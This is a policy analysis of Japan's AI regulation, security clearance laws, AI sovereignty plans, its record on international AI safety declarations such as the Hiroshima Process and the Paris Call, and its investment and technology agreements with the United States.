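Japan's treatment of the Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of how the government would behave. DeepSeek caused concern in January 2025 because it stored users' data in China and its model described the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, as Chinese territory. On 6 February, the government warned its ministries about DeepSeek but put no specific restrictions on private users. Many Japanese technology companies were soon adapting the models for their own products, as CSIS records. The case was fairly mild, however, and a model that had helped shut down a hospital would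 put ministers under much more pressure to act.

A large American company would probably follow Japanese guidance to protect its business. Guidance would do much less once a developer had published its model's weights, since anyone could already have copied them. Even a statutory ban could not recall those copies.

The Japanese government also has no clear right to test a model before its release. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024, is responsible for technical evaluation. The AI Promotion Act never names AISI, so it gives the institute no power to demand a model, inspect a developer or delay a release, although the ruling party's 2026 white paper says that the Act gave it a legal footing. AISI's tasks come from government decisions, and it can access unreleased models only with their developers' consent.

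The cabinet has tried to make AISI more capable without giving it such powers. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), from Japan's Cabinet Office, promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately and used Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about 200 people, as a benchmark. The 2026 revision directs AISI to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and ministries to use the results when they revise their rules. It also provides for exchanges with the American and British institutes. These exchanges matter because a US government test before release might be Japan's only official warning about an American model.

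The Act also does little to make Japan's market the bargaining asset that RAND describes. It creates no licence that Tokyo could refuse an American company, so the government would have to rely on procurement, other statutes or a new law to use market access as a threat.

### Arguments over the light touch

Hiroki Habuka defends the light approach in the CSIS paper, arguing that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing laws already cover. For example, a company that misuses personal data breaks the same law whether or not it uses AI. He also argues that start-ups often cannot afford elaborate safety departments, so official guidance on testing and contracts would help them more than new obligations. DeepSeek also showed that a fairly small and cheap model could be highly capable, which weakens the case for rules based on model size alone.

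Habuka recognises that if the government criticises a company for what it voluntarily disclosed and leaves alone one that disclosed nothing, others will learn to keep quiet. He therefore wants officials to use the information mainly to collect good practice, and to limit who sees sensitive material. That would probably encourage honest companies to cooperate, but it gives reckless companies no reason to.

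Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment in figures the Future of Privacy Forum cites, and the government also hopes that predictable and undemanding rules will attract developers. The Forum points out that computing power, data and skilled people also influence where companies invest, so light regulation alone may achieve little.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's overview of *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) says that Japan must fundamentally reconsider its habit of starting legislation only after a serious accident, because AI failures and cyberattacks could endanger lives and national security. It calls for stronger use of Article 16, an updated legal system and more auditing by AISI.

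The light approach is reasonable for familiar harms such as misuse of data, where a regulator can act after the first complaints and still prevent most of the damage. It is much weaker for a model that could cause a disaster the first time someone misuses it. In the revised Basic Plan, the government partly accepts this criticism by committing to review the AI Promotion Act in light of highly capable frontier AI.

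In July 2026, the government decided to create a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). One of the main reasons was the need to use AI more widely as the population shrinks, so the council may remove at least as many restrictions as it adds.

### State secrets and security clearances

Two laws now provide the clearances that Japanese staff would need for sensitive work in an American project. The Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets, which the Diet passed in December 2013, covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Ministers designate the secrets, and only people who pass a background check may handle them. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret they handle at work can go to prison for up to ten years. Most people cleared under this law have been officials,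 which left Japanese companies at a disadvantage when foreign partners wanted to discuss classified technology.

The second law extended the system to economic information. The Diet passed it in May 2024, and it took effect a year later. It protects government information about critical infrastructure and the supply chains for important goods, including material less sensitive than the 2013 law covers. The maximum prison sentence for a leak is five years. A company must satisfy the government that it can protect the information and then sign a contract. Its employees go through background checks, but only if they consent. The checks cover criminal records, past handling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health, finances and the nationality of close relatives. A clearance lasts for up to ten years.

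How useful these laws would be depends on the form of the project. In a state-run programme, Washington could pass secrets to the Japanese government, which could then share them with cleared researchers. Military applications would fit the 2013 law fairly well, and an AI system for defending the power grid might fit the 2024 law. Research on a general-purpose model would be harder to fit under either law, so Japan might have to amend its law before joining.

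If private laboratories ran the project, companies would own much of the valuable information. Neither law makes an American company's training methods a Japanese state secret. The laboratory would have to rely on contracts, trade-secret law and its own security checks, and American export controls could still prevent it from sharing the information. A Japanese clearance does not count as an American one, so the US government would have to decide whether to trust the Japanese checks.

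The clearance system may also conflict with the Basic Plan's aim of attracting leading AI researchers from abroad. Foreign researchers may find it harder to get clearance, especially if they have family in China or Russia. A Japanese laboratory might then have to keep some of its best people out of the joint project, or run separate teams for cleared and uncleared staff.

### The Basic Plan and "AI sovereignty"

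The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the government admits that Japan has fallen behind on investment and uses AI too little in daily life and work. It proposes using more AI first and then developing products from the experience and data. It favours fields where Japan already has strong industries or good data, including robots, vehicles and scientific research. It also says it will ensure Japan's "autonomy and indispensability" and will not rely solely on other countries for research and development.

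A revision followed within seven months. The Cabinet Office's draft (2026) is dated 19 June, and the cabinet approved the final text on 14 July (*Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026). Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the developments behind the revision.

The Cabinet Office's final text, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is much more specific about foreign dependence. It promises an "open" form of AI sovereignty, in which Japan cooperates with like-minded countries but avoids excessive dependence on any one country or company. It calls for more autonomy in computing, data and models for government, defence and critical infrastructure, so that these can keep working through a disruption. It also explicitly says that Japan should increase its negotiating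 power.

One method is to use several models and switch between them. The plan gives the example of GENAI, an AI service the government has introduced for 180,000 of its employees, which does not tie them to one supplier or model. Having several suppliers protects Japan if one company fails or raises its prices, but less well if all the best models come from the United States and Washington restricts them together. Japan would then need a domestic or downloaded model good enough to take over the essential work.

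The plan would also increase Japan's use of foreign frontier models in cyber defence, one of its most sensitive fields. It calls for the government to use "highly capable frontier AI" to search important systems for weaknesses and strengthen their defences, which at present means using foreign models. An older model may be adequate for drafting documents, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who has the latest one. The government therefore has reason to ask for early and secure access even if its domestic programme goes well.

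Many of these ideas appeared earlier in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). The paper distinguishes "sovereign AI", meaning possession of a domestic general-purpose model, from "AI sovereignty", meaning enough control and negotiating power over the whole system, from chips to applications. It rejects "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism" and says that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic. It recommends that Japan secure control or substitutes in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and use the best foreign technology elsewhere.

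The party still wants powerful domestic models, however. It wants the industry ministry to establish a foundation for AI agents that matches the top models on an independent performance index by 2027, a very ambitious target for a country with no frontier laboratory. Coming close would greatly improve Japan's outside option. Even if Japan missed by a wide margin, the party could use its broader definition of sovereignty to claim success through chip materials, robots and secure data centres.

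The concern about dependence predates the US order to Anthropic in June, although losing access may well have made it more urgent. The Japanese original of the white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May, and the English overview is from April.

### Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability

Strategic autonomy means that Japan does not depend on any one foreign country for essentials, and strategic indispensability means that it has technologies other countries cannot do without. The LDP combined the two ideas in a 2020 proposal on economic security, and they now appear throughout the government's AI plans.

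In the formula for joining an American project, autonomy mainly raises L, what Japan has left if access is cut off. Indispensability should raise p, the chance that access lasts, because the United States would also lose something if relations broke down.

The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan bases its case for Japan's indispensability on the chip supply chain. It puts Japan's share of the world market for chipmaking equipment at 28 per cent, second to the United States. Japan has 53 per cent of the market for silicon wafers and 78 per cent for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that manufacturers use to print circuits. The party admits that Japan's share is falling for some kinds of equipment, and that Japanese producers depend on other countries for raw materials and some parts.

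A large market share does not by itself give Japan much power over Washington. The goods must also be hard to replace quickly, and Japan must be able to survive the American response if it withholds them. Withholding them would also mean lost sales for Japanese companies. Indispensability is therefore more useful for persuading the United States to include Japan than for forcing a particular concession.

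The two aims can also compete for the same money and engineers. Better chip materials would make Japan more useful to American AI companies but would not give a Japanese hospital a backup model. A domestic model could serve as that backup, but the US government would have little reason to value it if American models were better.

### The revised security documents

The government plans to include similar aims in its three main security documents: the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. On 25 November 2026, the government presented an outline of their economic security sections to an LDP meeting, which broadly approved it. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), the documents will declare Japan's aim to be a leading AI nation after the United States and China. They will call for less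 reliance on foreign AI, heavy investment in automated driving and robotics, and technology that makes Japan indispensable.

The cabinet had not adopted the documents by 5 December. According to Brookings' *Japan’s national security*, their release is expected later in the month. *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television, gives a target date of 18 December. The report is hostile to Japan's defence policy, but the broadcaster has little reason to invent the date. The wording on AI could still change before then.

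The government's aim of ranking third in AI, behind the United States and China, suggests that it does not expect to match American AI and would accept a subordinate position, at least in capability. But the reported outline doesn't say how the government would measure success. Japan might rank third in industrial robots, for example, and still have no good replacement for an American general-purpose model.

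The defence documents are also likely to tie Japan more closely to the United States. Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy* reports that the government is considering a commitment to work with the United States to strengthen Japan's ability to prevent an enemy from achieving the aims of an attack. This would be easier if Japanese and American forces' AI systems could exchange data and work together.

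The Defence Ministry's AI vision, from late November, tries to reconcile closer cooperation with independence. According to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), Japan wants systems that work with its allies' systems but do not depend on a single vendor. The white paper goes further and calls for defence systems that Japan can control by itself. An American model would probably meet that requirement only if it ran on Japanese military computers and Washington could not disable it remotely.

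### How far plans predict conduct

Japanese plans have a reasonable record of leading to institutions and programmes. The AI Promotion Act followed several years of party white papers, and the headquarters, the guidelines and the Basic Plan followed the Act. The first plan promised a government AI service, which was in wide use by the time of the second. The July plan adopted the white paper's ideas on AI sovereignty, Article 16 and AISI within about two months. A proposal supported by both the ruling party and the responsible ministries therefore has a good chance of becoming policy.

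The proposals of early 2024 show the risk of relying on this too much. They too had support from the ruling party and the Cabinet Office, but within a year the government had dropped the idea of special rules for large models. Opinion in Washington and the balance of seats in the Diet had both changed. An actual American offer could have a much greater effect, especially during a crisis over Taiwan or after a rapid advance in AI.

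The wording of the plans also leaves the government a lot of freedom. Most measures name the responsible ministries but have no deadline or budget, and the plans do not define "excessive" dependence. Tokyo could cite the same plan to refuse a long contract with one American supplier or to sign it, on the grounds that Japanese companies provided the data centres.

The plans therefore show what Japan will fund and buy more clearly than what it would concede in negotiations. Continuity in government, defence and critical infrastructure is a repeated aim, so Japanese negotiators would very probably raise the security of access in those fields. The plans contain much less on whether Japan would give up training large models in exchange for secure access. The Act's objective of keeping development in Japan counts against such a deal, but the cabinet could allow one by rewriting the Basic Plan,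 which does not require the Diet's approval.

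## The Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's record on AI safety declarations

The AI Promotion Act directs the government to take an active part in writing international rules, which Japan had already been doing for two years when the Diet passed the act. Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary rules for AI developers that it launched in 2023 as chair of the G7. Japan has also signed a series of international statements on AI safety, including one that the United States refused to sign and probably another that the United States did not sign. This record gives some idea of how much say Japan would want in an American AGI project.

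### From Hiroshima to a code of conduct

Prime Minister Takaichi dates Japan's role in writing AI rules to 2016, when she was communications minister and Japan chaired the G7. In *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), a message to supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process, she recalled that Japan had proposed international principles for AI development at a ministerial meeting in 2016.

The G7 returned to the subject after ChatGPT became popular. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, following the leaders' summit in Hiroshima. On 30 October, the leaders published eleven guiding principles and an eleven-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The principles state the aims, and the code explains in more detail what developers should do.

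Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after they release a model, including by hiring people to attack it. They should publish its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect its weights from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible. The code also lists dangers to test for, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Loss of control was therefore on Japan's diplomatic agenda three years before Takaichi raised it in Paris.

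In December 2023 the G7 added principles for everyone who supplies or uses AI, and combined them with its earlier texts in one policy framework. Each government can apply the texts in its own way. That made agreement possible between the European Union, which was about to adopt a binding law, and the United States and Japan, which preferred voluntary measures. It also lets a government support the process without changing its laws.

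### What companies report

The code is voluntary, so it has little effect if nobody can tell who follows it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers agreed to develop a framework for monitoring compliance, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which researches and coordinates policy for mostly rich countries, opened the reporting framework in February 2025 after a trial.

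A company that takes part fills in a long questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover seven subjects:

- how the company identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- how its work benefits society

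For example, a developer might describe how it classifies dangers and whether it brings in outside experts to test its models. It does not have to hand over the test results or the model.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank. Some of the others were small firms that do not train large models.

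The OECD does not audit the answers, and the framework has no penalty for reporting falsely or not reporting. The main check is that competitors, journalists and researchers can compare what a company has published with what it does. This works fairly well for claims about public documents but badly for claims about internal security, which outsiders cannot observe.

The OECD analysed the first twenty reports in September 2025. It found that developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to test their models, and that large technology companies were generally ahead, especially in considering risks to society. Few other organisations used technical tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. The findings rely on companies' own accounts, and careless developers are less likely to submit reports because reporting is voluntary, so the results probably make the industry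 look better than it is.

The framework would give Japan only modest oversight of an American project. Japanese officials could read the same public answers as everyone else, but could not demand a missing detail or delay a release. But several leading American companies have already accepted the framework, so Washington would give up almost nothing by agreeing to continue it.

### The Friends Group

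Japan has put more effort into recruiting countries than into making the code stricter. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments, inside and outside the G7, that support the aims of the process. Members exchange information but take on no legal duties. The communications ministry counted 59 member countries and regions in November 2025. In remarks prepared for an AI summit in India in February 2026, Takaichi put the number at 60 and announced that members' ministers would meet in Tokyo in March.

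The group also has companies as partners, and an Indian AI company had just joined them. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) said that Japan would expand the group further, including in the Global South.

The group gives Japan a larger diplomatic role than its AI industry alone would. If Japan negotiated over an American project, it could claim some understanding of what 60 governments want from AI rules, but it could not speak for them, because governments that join the group do not authorize Japan to negotiate on their behalf. Members have also promised so little that they would lose nothing by ignoring a request from Japan.

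### Which declarations Japan and the United States signed

The table lists major texts since 2023 on which both countries' positions are reasonably clear. All are voluntary except the Council of Europe convention, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

| Text | Date | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
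| Seoul Declaration, from the second summit | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Opened September 2024 | Yes, in February 2025 | Yes, in September 2024 |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Very probably | No |

The two countries diverged because American policy changed. Joe Biden's administration accepted the first four texts and Trump's has accepted neither of the last two, while Japan has kept signing under three prime ministers. Japan's signatures since 2025 therefore suggest consistency more than a decision to oppose Washington. The same record gives Japan reason to doubt that an American promise on AI would survive a change of president.

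About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, supported the February 2025 statement, which called for open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI and covered jobs, energy use and market concentration. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, but because it thought the text included too little on national security and how global governance would work. A refusal to sign therefore does not by itself mean that a government cares less about safety.

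The timing suggests that Tokyo saw little danger in signing. Prime Minister Ishiba had held his first summit with Trump only four days earlier and had strong reasons not to offend him. Many other countries also signed, including most of Washington's European allies. There is no public sign that the Trump administration penalised Japan or the others for signing.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

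French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of whom joined by video. The resulting Paris Call is much more specific about the dangers of frontier models than the 2025 statement. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments.

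The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them.

The second concerns responsibility. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate". They must also be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

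The third is to share information and warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it covers some of the most important American developers even though the US government did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting and that Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised the Call as too weak. The criticism is fair, because the Call sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be and no penalty for breaking a promise.

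Accounts differ on whether Japan signed the declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), from the day of the meeting, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It adds that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch foreign ministry's list, from the following day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc still counted six states that evening, and *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed.

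The Dutch list is probably more up to date. Its text includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, as does the host's version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian text lacks the word, so it looks like an earlier draft. Both news reports are consistent with the first list of six.

The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian one, so an official could conceivably have confused the company with its country. But that would not explain why Britain and Sierra Leone were added. A statement from Japan's foreign ministry confirming or denying a signature would settle the matter, but none is known. On current evidence, Japan very probably signed, perhaps after the meeting, and gave the decision little publicity.

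Takaichi's own remarks clearly favoured cooperation. She told the meeting that cutting-edge AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that its effects crossed borders, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also wanted countries to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. She did not say what Japan would do about loss of control, but her mention of it before other leaders is notable because Japan's domestic debate has been mainly about cyberattacks, productivity and dependence on foreign suppliers.

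### A summit in Japan

In the same speech, Takaichi repeated that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. She had first told government agencies to work on this in December 2025, as Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025) reported. Macron supported the idea when he and Takaichi met on 1 April 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). On 10 July she instructed Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, to move quickly on arrangements with other countries, according to the prime minister's office.

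The April meeting also produced a joint statement on AI, in which the two leaders backed international governance along the lines of the Hiroshima process. They agreed to cooperate more closely on safety risks and to work with a wider range of partners and suppliers, which also serves Japan's wish to depend less on the United States. They set up a regular dialogue between senior officials, who first met in Paris on 19 June (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI*, 2026). This declaration led to a meeting within three months, though a meeting is a small commitment.

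A summit would be more demanding because Japan would have to draft a text, persuade governments to support it and accept some of the blame if they refused. Firm limits on frontier models might keep the United States away, but a text mild enough for the Trump administration to sign might add little to what the G7 agreed in 2023.

### A bridge or an easy signature

Supporters of Japan's approach can present it as a bridge between Washington and governments that want stronger rules. Japan is a close American ally and has working relations with France and the many developing countries in the Friends Group. Washington accepted the Hiroshima code, and the G7 still gives Japan a forum that includes the United States. On 20 October 2026, the group's digital ministers discussed the security of frontier AI, and the chair's statement raised the possibility of a high-level expert group, according to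 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. A chair's statement is not a text signed by every member, but it keeps the discussion going.

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) makes the most practical case for such a role, though only for military AI. Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, writes that some states want to deploy AI quickly while others want legal and technical safeguards first. She argues that American allies could connect the two sides through Pax Silica, the supply-chain group. Its members could agree on standards for testing, security and incident reports, and make compliance a condition for procurement or shared computing power. Washington would have a reason to listen because it needs its partners' materials, equipment and data.

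This plan would require Japan to attach conditions to things Washington wants, which is much harder than signing a declaration. Ariga herself explains that allies may hesitate because their forces need to work with American systems, and closer integration makes them more dependent on American software and testing. Under its 2026 strategy, the US military aims to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release. A Japanese force that kept pace might use models that had not passed the safeguards its government publicly supports.

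The more sceptical reading is that Japan signs these texts because they require almost nothing of it. It has no frontier laboratory, so promises about shutting down or disclosing frontier models apply mainly to companies in other countries. The Paris Call demands strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so Japan can choose fairly lenient ones. Japan also prefers guidelines to penalties in its domestic policy, which makes it easy to support declarations that add more guidelines.

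Signing a declaration on AI can have diplomatic consequences. Ariga reports that only 35 of the 85 states at a 2026 summit on military AI signed its final declaration, compared with more than 60 at each of the two previous summits. Neither the United States nor China signed. She suggests that some governments held back because they were unsure of their relations with one or the other. Ariga does not say whether Japan signed, but the fall in support suggests that American allies consider Washington's reaction when a declaration concerns military power.

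The sceptical reading explains the signatures better. Japan's support for the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts is weak evidence of its priorities, because it would probably have signed them whether it cared deeply about safety or only wanted to be seen taking part. There is also no known case of Japan persuading the Trump administration to accept a rule the administration had rejected. The case for Japan as a bridge rests more on work beyond the signatures that takes staff and political attention, such as running the Friends Group for over two years and planning a summit.

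Changes in Japanese law would be stronger evidence. If the promised review of the AI Promotion Act gave AISI the power to demand a model for testing, Japan would be accepting friction with American developers for safety. The Paris Call's promises on whistleblowers and liability could be a similar test, because the government would have to check whether existing law fulfils them and fill any gaps.

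Japan's record suggests that it would ask to take part in discussions of safety standards for an American AGI project, and would probably accept a consultative role. It has spent years promoting voluntary rules and has not insisted on a power to block other countries' models. The declarations do not show whether Japan would keep asking for that role if the United States offered better access to models in exchange for dropping the request, because Japan has never had to give up anything comparable in order to sign.

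## Agreements with Washington and Japan's bargaining power

Unlike its declarations on AI safety, Japan's recent agreements with Washington involve real costs. In 2025 it pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States. Later agreements cover joint research, missile production and the supply chains behind AI. Together, the agreements show what terms Tokyo has accepted from a stronger partner, but the threat of tariffs makes it hard to tell how much of this it wanted.

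### The $550 billion pledge

The pledge came out of trade talks. Trump had announced a 25 per cent tariff on Japanese goods, and in July 2025 he agreed to cap it at 15 per cent in return for the investment. The two governments signed the terms on 4 September in the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Memorandum of Understanding*. The money should go to American projects in fields such as chips, energy and AI by 19 January 2029, the day before Trump's term ends. The total is about an eighth of Japan's annual economic output, though Japanese officials have said most of it will be loans and loan guarantees.

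Washington controls how Japan's $550 billion investment is used. A committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president chooses among them. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. The United States or its nominees manage the company that holds each investment. Before making a recommendation, the American committee should consult a second committee with members from both countries. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Outlines Formation of Consultative Committee for $550 Billion U.S. Investment*, Japan planned to send director-level officials from its foreign, industry and finance ministries. They can raise strategic and legal concerns but have no vote on the choice.

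Japan may decline to fund any project "in its sole discretion". If it declines, the president may raise tariffs on Japanese goods to whatever rate he chooses. The Japan Times called this a "boomerang" clause. The day after the signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not keep to the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025).

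The division of the proceeds also favours the United States. If Japan put $10 billion into a 20-year project at 5 per cent interest, it would be due $1 billion in the first year, half in interest and half in repaid capital. The United States would receive an equal amount, although Japan had put up the money. The project would therefore need to generate $2 billion, a return of 20 per cent, before Japan got its full $1 billion. The United States would take 90 per cent of anything above that. If the project generated only $1.2 billion, Japan would get $600 million and the shortfall would carry over.

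Refusing a later project would reduce Japan's income from this one. Japan would lose its claim to the interest until the United States had gained as much as Japan had refused to pay. If $2 billion came in during the first year, Japan's share would fall from $1 billion to $600 million.

None of this is legally binding. Under its own terms, the memorandum is an administrative understanding that either government can end in writing at any time. The United States can enforce it through tariffs, but Japan has no similar protection. Even if Japan pays on time, the United States says only that it "does not intend" to raise the agreed rates. Beyond lower tariffs, Japan's clearest gain is that its companies should be chosen over comparable foreign suppliers where feasible.

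The governments announced the first six projects in February and March 2026. The largest of the first three was a $33 billion gas-fired power plant in Ohio, which a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank is to run. In September, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said that AI and chips would be a major part of the next round (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*). The first chip project followed on 15 October, a factory in New York State that will cost about $10 billion and could grow to $21 billion (春夏冬, 2026, *対米投資で初の半導体案件、NY州に約100億ドル*). Akazawa praised the project, and Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026) presents it as important to the two countries' lead in AI.

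Japan is therefore already helping to pay for the power and chips that an American AGI project would use. But the memorandum gives Japan no right to the resulting chips, computing time or models. Of the five questions about a junior role, Japan has settled what it will contribute but not yet what access it will get.

The pledge is sometimes confused with a longer list of business plans that the two governments published during Trump's visit to Tokyo in October 2025. The text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025) includes a $350 million American battery-materials plant, with Japanese suppliers and customers under consideration. The governments expressed a "strong expectation" that such plans would advance, but this did not commit anyone to spend money.

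### Research and military cooperation

The Technology Prosperity Deal, which ministers signed on the same visit, covers AI more directly. In the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025), the governments say they intend to cooperate on AI for science and industry, through bodies such as the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the US National Science Foundation. They also plan to cooperate on advanced chips and computing, promote exports of both countries' AI, and protect sensitive technology more strictly. Japan's AI Safety Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to improve their understanding of advanced models.

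The deal creates no legal duties and commits neither government to spending money. If one government wants to leave and the two cannot agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after notice. It does not provide for either country to have access to the other's frontier models, or for AISI to test American models before release.

The text of the agreement with Japan refers to a "Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem", as if the two countries were equals. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents the deals as "redefining American technological leadership". Tokyo probably valued the more equal wording, but gained no power from it. Britain signed a similar deal a month before Japan did, and Washington suspended work on it in December 2025 over trade disagreements. Washington could also suspend work on Japan's deal.

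Some joint AI research has firmer support. In April 2024 the two governments announced $110 million, mostly from companies, for two university partnerships: the University of Washington with Tsukuba, and Carnegie Mellon with Keio. The agreement on the Genesis Mission is worth $1 billion. Neither that agreement nor the university partnerships would put Japanese staff inside a laboratory that trains frontier models.

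Military AI cooperation is narrower still. In December 2023 the two defence ministries agreed to joint research on AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly alongside Japan's next fighter jet. A specific project with work for both sides is better evidence of trust than a general promise to cooperate. But software that flies a drone is very different from a general-purpose model, and no known agreement includes Japan in American military work on frontier AI.

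The summit between Takaichi and Trump on 19 March 2026 dealt mainly with more familiar weapons. According to CSIS, the leaders agreed to speed up production in Japan of a missile-defence interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, and to study a Japanese role in making AMRAAM air-to-air missiles. Tokyo also committed to building a secure "sovereign" cloud for government data, partly to make it easier to share information with the United States. The cloud shows how the two aims can fit together, since Japan would control the system and Washington would have more reason to trust it with secrets. A similar system could one day hold a copy of an American AI model, although the leaders are not known to have discussed that.

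### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven countries, including Japan. Its founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), encourages partnership on everything from minerals to "frontier foundation models". Members also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This is the closest thing to a promise of model access in any of Japan's published agreements with Washington, but it is weak. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding, and six months later the US order to Anthropic cut off foreign users, including those in founding member countries.

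Japan's position as a founder has also become less exclusive. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that working groups would draw on each partner's expertise. That would suit Japan, which has more to offer than most members, but the working groups may not have any power over American policy.

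In November 2026 a smaller group went further when the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to work together to protect sensitive technology, including materials, know-how and manufacturing capability, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposes five working groups.

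Practical support is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry it out. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, compared with the $550 billion Japan has pledged to the United States. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much the department had spent.

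The declaration could still affect Japan's bargaining position. Its definition of sensitive technology clearly fits Japanese chip materials and equipment, and Japan has now called protecting them a shared task. Withholding them from the United States would contradict that statement, but restricting sales to China would not. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of forming an exclusive circle and politicising the AI supply chain. The declaration may therefore harm Japan's relations with Beijing, even though it guarantees Japan little from Washington.

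| Agreement | Main Japanese commitment | Main American commitment | Legal duty | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment memorandum, September 2025 | $550 billion for projects the president selects | Tariffs no higher than agreed | None | Tariffs and a lower return |
| Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Joint research, shared standards, stricter protection of technology | The same | None, and no money | Wish to keep cooperating |
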